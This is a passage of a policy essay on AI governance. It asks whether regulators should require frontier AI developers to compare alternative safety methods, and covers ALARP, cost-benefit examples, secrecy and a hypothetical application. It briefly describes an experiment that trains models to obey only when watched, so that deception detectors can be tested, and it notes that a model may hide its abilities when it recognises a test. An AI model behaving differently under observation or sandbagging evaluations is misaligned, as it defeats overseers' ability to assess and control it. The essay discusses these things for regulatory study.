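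Each step in this example deals with the risk left by the previous one, so the developer never has to ask whether it started with the right method. Feakins and colleagues mention elsewhere that a developer could change the training data. A filter that removed most of the dangerous material might work better than either kind of refusal training, especially if anyone can retrain the model. British nuclear inspectors prefer an analysis to start with the safest option, which here might have been such a filter.

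*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) makes a full comparison for a much simpler use of AI, replacing the inspectors who look for faults in X-ray images of welds. The team includes staff of Britain's Health and Safety Executive. They compared an inspector, the software alone and a hybrid in which the software refers the most serious-looking faults to an inspector. An inspector costs £350 per image, and the team assumed that inspectors never make mistakes, which is the assumption least favourable to the software.

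The software missed 2 of the 64 cracked welds in its test. By the team's figures, the hybrid costs about £300 less than an inspector for a sound weld but about £2,100 more for a cracked one, because a missed crack can cause an expensive failure. If cracks are the only faults, the hybrid is better only when more than 87.2% of the welds are sound. Di Francesco and colleagues add that retraining the software could change the ranking.

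They could do this calculation because they had estimates of how often the software fails and what a failure costs. Outsiders lack such figures for frontier AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies hazards in the way AI companies use their own models but does not rank them, because the data needed to estimate their likelihood and severity are not public.

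Without those figures, ALARP could require very different amounts of spending. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion and a safety method would halve its probability. Under the earlier limit of ten times the harm prevented, the developer must spend up to £500 million a year if the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but only £5 million if it is 1 in 10 million.

Feakins and colleagues point out that the harm from an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, and present ALARP as a way around the problem. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so under ALARP the developer would have to adopt every measure that helped at all. A developer can use ALARP to decide when to stop adding measures only if the estimate of the harm is finite.

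### Can a ranking replace a risk estimate?

Nobody can measure the risk of losing control of AI from experience alone, because each trial would be an entire project to build and release an advanced system. Supporters of comparison can argue that the regulator should therefore rely on a ranking of the alternative methods, as it could with the two barriers in the earlier example.

But the ranking may be wrong, because a method that does better against every attack the testers imagined can do worse against one they missed. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety testing with the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A pass mark based on the same AI safety tests would have the same flaw, so this doesn't favour either approach.

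*Affirmative safety* describes an experiment that could make some rankings more trustworthy. Researchers would train some models to follow instructions only when they infer that someone is watching, and others to follow them always. The developer would have to tell the two kinds apart by examining their internal workings, using only situations where both behave identically. A regulator could test rival detection methods on the same hundred models, because the researchers would know which kind each model was. But deception trained into a model deliberately may be easier to find than deception that arises by accident.

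Buhl and colleagues note that only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. This makes a comparison more valuable, because each company's choice of method affects a great many people. It also makes requiring one practical, because these companies have ample resources and regulators would have few applications to review.

An early choice of safety method may also spread, because once a regulator has accepted one developer's argument for a method, other developers have a reason to copy it. The templates that Buhl and colleagues suggest to reduce paperwork would make copying easier. A published comparison could also lead developers to adopt the same method, so it should identify a good second method in case the one ranked first turns out to have a defect.

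### Speed, secrecy, staff and delay

Developers update their models almost every week, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which concludes that regulators should oversee companies rather than individual models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose a comparison takes three months. If its ranking holds for nine months from the start of the comparison, regulators can use it for six months, but if it holds for only three, it expires as the comparison ends.

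This is a good objection to requiring a new comparison for every update, but most updates probably don't change which safety method is best. The regulator could require a new comparison only after a change that might affect the ranking, such as giving the model new tools.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Publishing a thorough comparison could help attackers by showing which attacks defeat which method, and may also reveal how a company trains its models. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to confidential material under strict agreements, then publishing a summary and sending the full report to the company's leaders and sometimes to regulators. In Sweden, outside critics had the most effect, but outsiders who see only a summary can contest much less.

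A regulator that received every developer's safety case could also compare the methods itself, so no developer would have to describe its rivals' work. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to keep up with the latest practices. Regulators would still have to be careful not to reveal one developer's methods to another. If a regulator asked company A why it had not tried a particular monitoring technique, A might guess that company B was using it.

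The work would also need expert staff. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and that nobody oversees AI developers to a similar degree. In the earlier example, developers submitted 60 models a year. If each comparison took four reviewers three months, the agency would need 60 full-time reviewers, only about a thousandth as many as there are bank examiners. But it would have to compete for them with the companies they review.

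Delay could also send users to less careful developers. Suppose a careful developer has 10 million users and its model causes 1 unit of harm per million users each month, while a careless rival's model causes 3 units. A comparison delays the careful developer's next model by two months, then reduces that model's harm to 0.8 units per million users each month for a year.

If 1 million users switch to the rival during the delay and then return, they suffer 4 extra units of harm, while the improvement prevents 24. If they never return, the duty does more harm than good, because the extra harm rises to 28 and the improvement, which now reaches only 9 million people, prevents about 22.

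Applying the duty to both developers removes this problem, unless the careless one is in a country without such a rule. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races in which investment in safety can also increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. A favourable comparison might have the same effect by giving a developer false confidence.

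### How far the analogies hold

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. These works often mention that AI is software, changes quickly, is controlled by private companies and is hard to inspect. Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can still be useful, partly because it shows which policies would not work for AI.

Decades of study can be justified for a nuclear waste repository, which is built once and expected to last for hundreds of thousands of years. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on the developer's own computers and replace it within months, but it cannot get back the copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. The case for a long comparison before approval is therefore much stronger for a published model than for one the developer still controls.

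A drug stays the same after approval, so regulators can combine evidence from thousands of patients who took the same molecule. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies that build on an AI model can retrain it or connect it to new software, and either change can alter the risk. The FDA has mostly approved AI medical devices whose algorithms are fixed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised no devices based on generative AI and questions whether the agency's approach would work for them.

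A drug trial also usually compares one treatment with another, whereas an AI developer would have to compare whole sets of safeguards.

Comparing AI safety methods can also be dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that fails its trials is unlikely to harm anyone, while a thief could steal an AI model and use it. To measure how much a safety method helps, a developer usually needs a copy of the model that lacks the method, and that copy is the most dangerous version. A requirement to compare methods would need to include strict security for the test models.

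The findings about applicants seem to carry over better to AI. The Swedish waste company had little reason to investigate boreholes, and some drug companies tested their products against weak rivals. An AI developer that has already committed money and staff to one safety method has similar reasons to favour it, even though its technology is different.

### When to require a comparison

A conditional duty to compare alternatives would apply only to the models that justify the effort. Koessler and colleagues note that a regulator could use criteria other than ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") in the middle band of risk. An alternatives analysis could be one of them. But it is hard to place a model in a band when nobody can estimate its risk, so a regulator might have to sort models by capability instead.

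The usual measure of capability is the amount of computing used to train a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that this measure could fail if developers find other ways to improve their models. A fixed threshold would also cover smaller companies as computing became cheaper. A regulator could instead test what the model can do, but a model that recognises the test might hide its abilities.

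A regulator could also require a comparison only when a fixed standard doesn't settle whether to approve a model. Suppose the limit is a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and three independent teams estimate the model's risk. If all three estimates are well below the limit, the regulator approves the model without a comparison, and if all are above it, the regulator refuses. If the estimates are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200,000, the regulator asks for a comparison because it cannot tell whether the model meets the limit.

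This rule would reward developers for poor evidence if a comparison were the easier test to pass. A company that expected all three teams' estimates to exceed the limit could withhold data to make the teams disagree. To avoid this, an AI regulator could put the burden of proof on the developer, as EU chemicals law does, and refuse permission until the developer had shown that no practicable method would do better. The regulator would still need a reason to think the remaining risk was worth taking.

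When a comparison is made may matter as much as what triggers it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies should begin by notifying the government of large training runs. As models became more capable, the government might require a risk assessment before training, and eventually permission. Training a frontier model already takes a lot of planning, so a comparison made during planning might add little delay, and the developer could still filter the training data.

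### A hypothetical application

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer asks to release the model with refusal training as its main protection. The regulator wants refusal training compared with two rival methods, circuit breaking and training a new model on filtered data.

The developer gives each method 40 attempts and the same computing time, and records every attempt. It adjusts the methods so that the treated models refuse no more than 2% of harmless requests. It tests filtering on a smaller model, because training another full-sized one would cost $150 million. The regulator appoints a reviewer, who writes the final test questions and may add one option. The reviewer adds a combination of refusal training and circuit breaking. All the figures below are invented:

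| Option | Ordinary harmful requests answered | Skilled attackers' requests answered | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment (baseline) | 60% | 90% | None |
| Refusal training (proposed) | 1% | 30% | $1 million |
| Circuit breaking | 2% | 12% | $1.5 million |
| Filtered data | 4% | 10% | $150 million |
| Refusal training and circuit breaking (reviewer's option) | 1% | 8% | $2.5 million |

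Refusal training looks excellent against the baseline, but it beats circuit breaking only if skilled attackers make fewer than about 5% of the harmful requests. The developer rejects circuit breaking because it believes they make 1%, and it has to support this with records from its existing models. It rejects filtering because of the cost, which is reasonable now that training has begun. But filtering before training would have cost under $1.5 million if it takes less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

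The reviewer's option is harder to reject. It works as well as the proposed method against ordinary requests, lets through nearly three-quarters fewer requests from skilled attackers, and costs $1.5 million more. A procedural duty would allow the developer to explain its objections and still release the model with refusal training alone, whereas ALARP would require it to show that the extra cost was grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented.

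The application also describes the alternative of not releasing the model. People would then continue to use the developer's older model, which answers 3% of ordinary harmful requests and 25% of skilled attackers' requests. These percentages don't show which model is more dangerous, because one answer from the newer model may be far more useful to an attacker than many from the older one. The regulator still has to estimate how much harm the new model could do and weigh it against the benefits of release.

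The permission expires after a year, or sooner if the developer gives the model new tools or substantially retrains it. Buhl and colleagues include a similar condition in their sample safety case: the developer must replace the case once the model improves beyond a stated margin. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. An expiry date is stronger than a promise of later research. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

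### How a developer could game it

The developer could follow every rule in the example and still make its own method look better. If its engineers have worked on refusal training for years and have never used circuit breaking, forty attempts per method are not an equal effort. The regulator could ask a team that specialises in the rival method to tune it, or pay a bonus for improving that method's score.

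The 2% limit on refusing harmless requests could also favour one method. Refusal training might perform better at a 2% limit, and circuit breaking at 1%. The developer would know this from its own experiments, so the reviewer should choose the limit or ask for results at several limits. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to define their own measures instead of just checking the ones the company prefers.

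A developer that dislikes filtering can finish training before it applies for approval. Filtering is then too expensive, as it was in the example. Requiring developers to apply before training would prevent this, but they would know less about what their models could do.

It could also avoid the expiry rule by making many small changes. If further training of more than 10% triggers a new comparison, eight rounds that each add 9% would nearly double the total training without triggering one. The rule should therefore count all the training since the last comparison.

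A reviewer who depends on the developer for future work may also distort the comparison by adding a weak option that is easy to reject. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial interests and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A hostile reviewer may add an option that takes a year to test. A limit on the time and cost of testing the added option would address this, though it might also exclude a promising method that needs longer development.

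### What evidence would settle the dispute

A regulator could test whether outside options matter by randomly assigning applications to two groups and letting a reviewer add an option in only one of them. Suppose that 5% of developers change their method after writing their own comparison, and 30% do so when a reviewer adds an option. The regulator would need about 43 applications in each group to detect that difference reliably, according to the formula used for drug trials. At 60 models a year, filling both groups would take about 17 months.

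If developers changed their methods and the new ones failed less often in use, supporters of a fixed standard would have to accept that it had been letting worse methods through. There would be little reason to keep requiring comparisons if almost nobody changed methods, or if the changes improved only test scores. The case for the requirement would also be weaker if careful developers permanently lost users while waiting for approval.

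Researchers could also check whether comparisons made before release predict which method works better afterwards. Developers already record some failures of their released models, and a regulator could ask two companies with different safety methods to count failures in the same way. The companies' models and users would differ, so the counts would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but they would cover attacks the testers had not thought of.

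The case for a conditional duty to compare alternatives depends on how well independent teams can estimate risk. If their estimates regularly agreed to within a factor of two or three and later experience supported them, a fixed standard could settle most applications, and few developers would need to compare alternatives. Ziosi and colleagues find that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. If estimates continue to differ by a factor of a hundred, a duty meant for exceptional cases would apply to nearly every frontier model.
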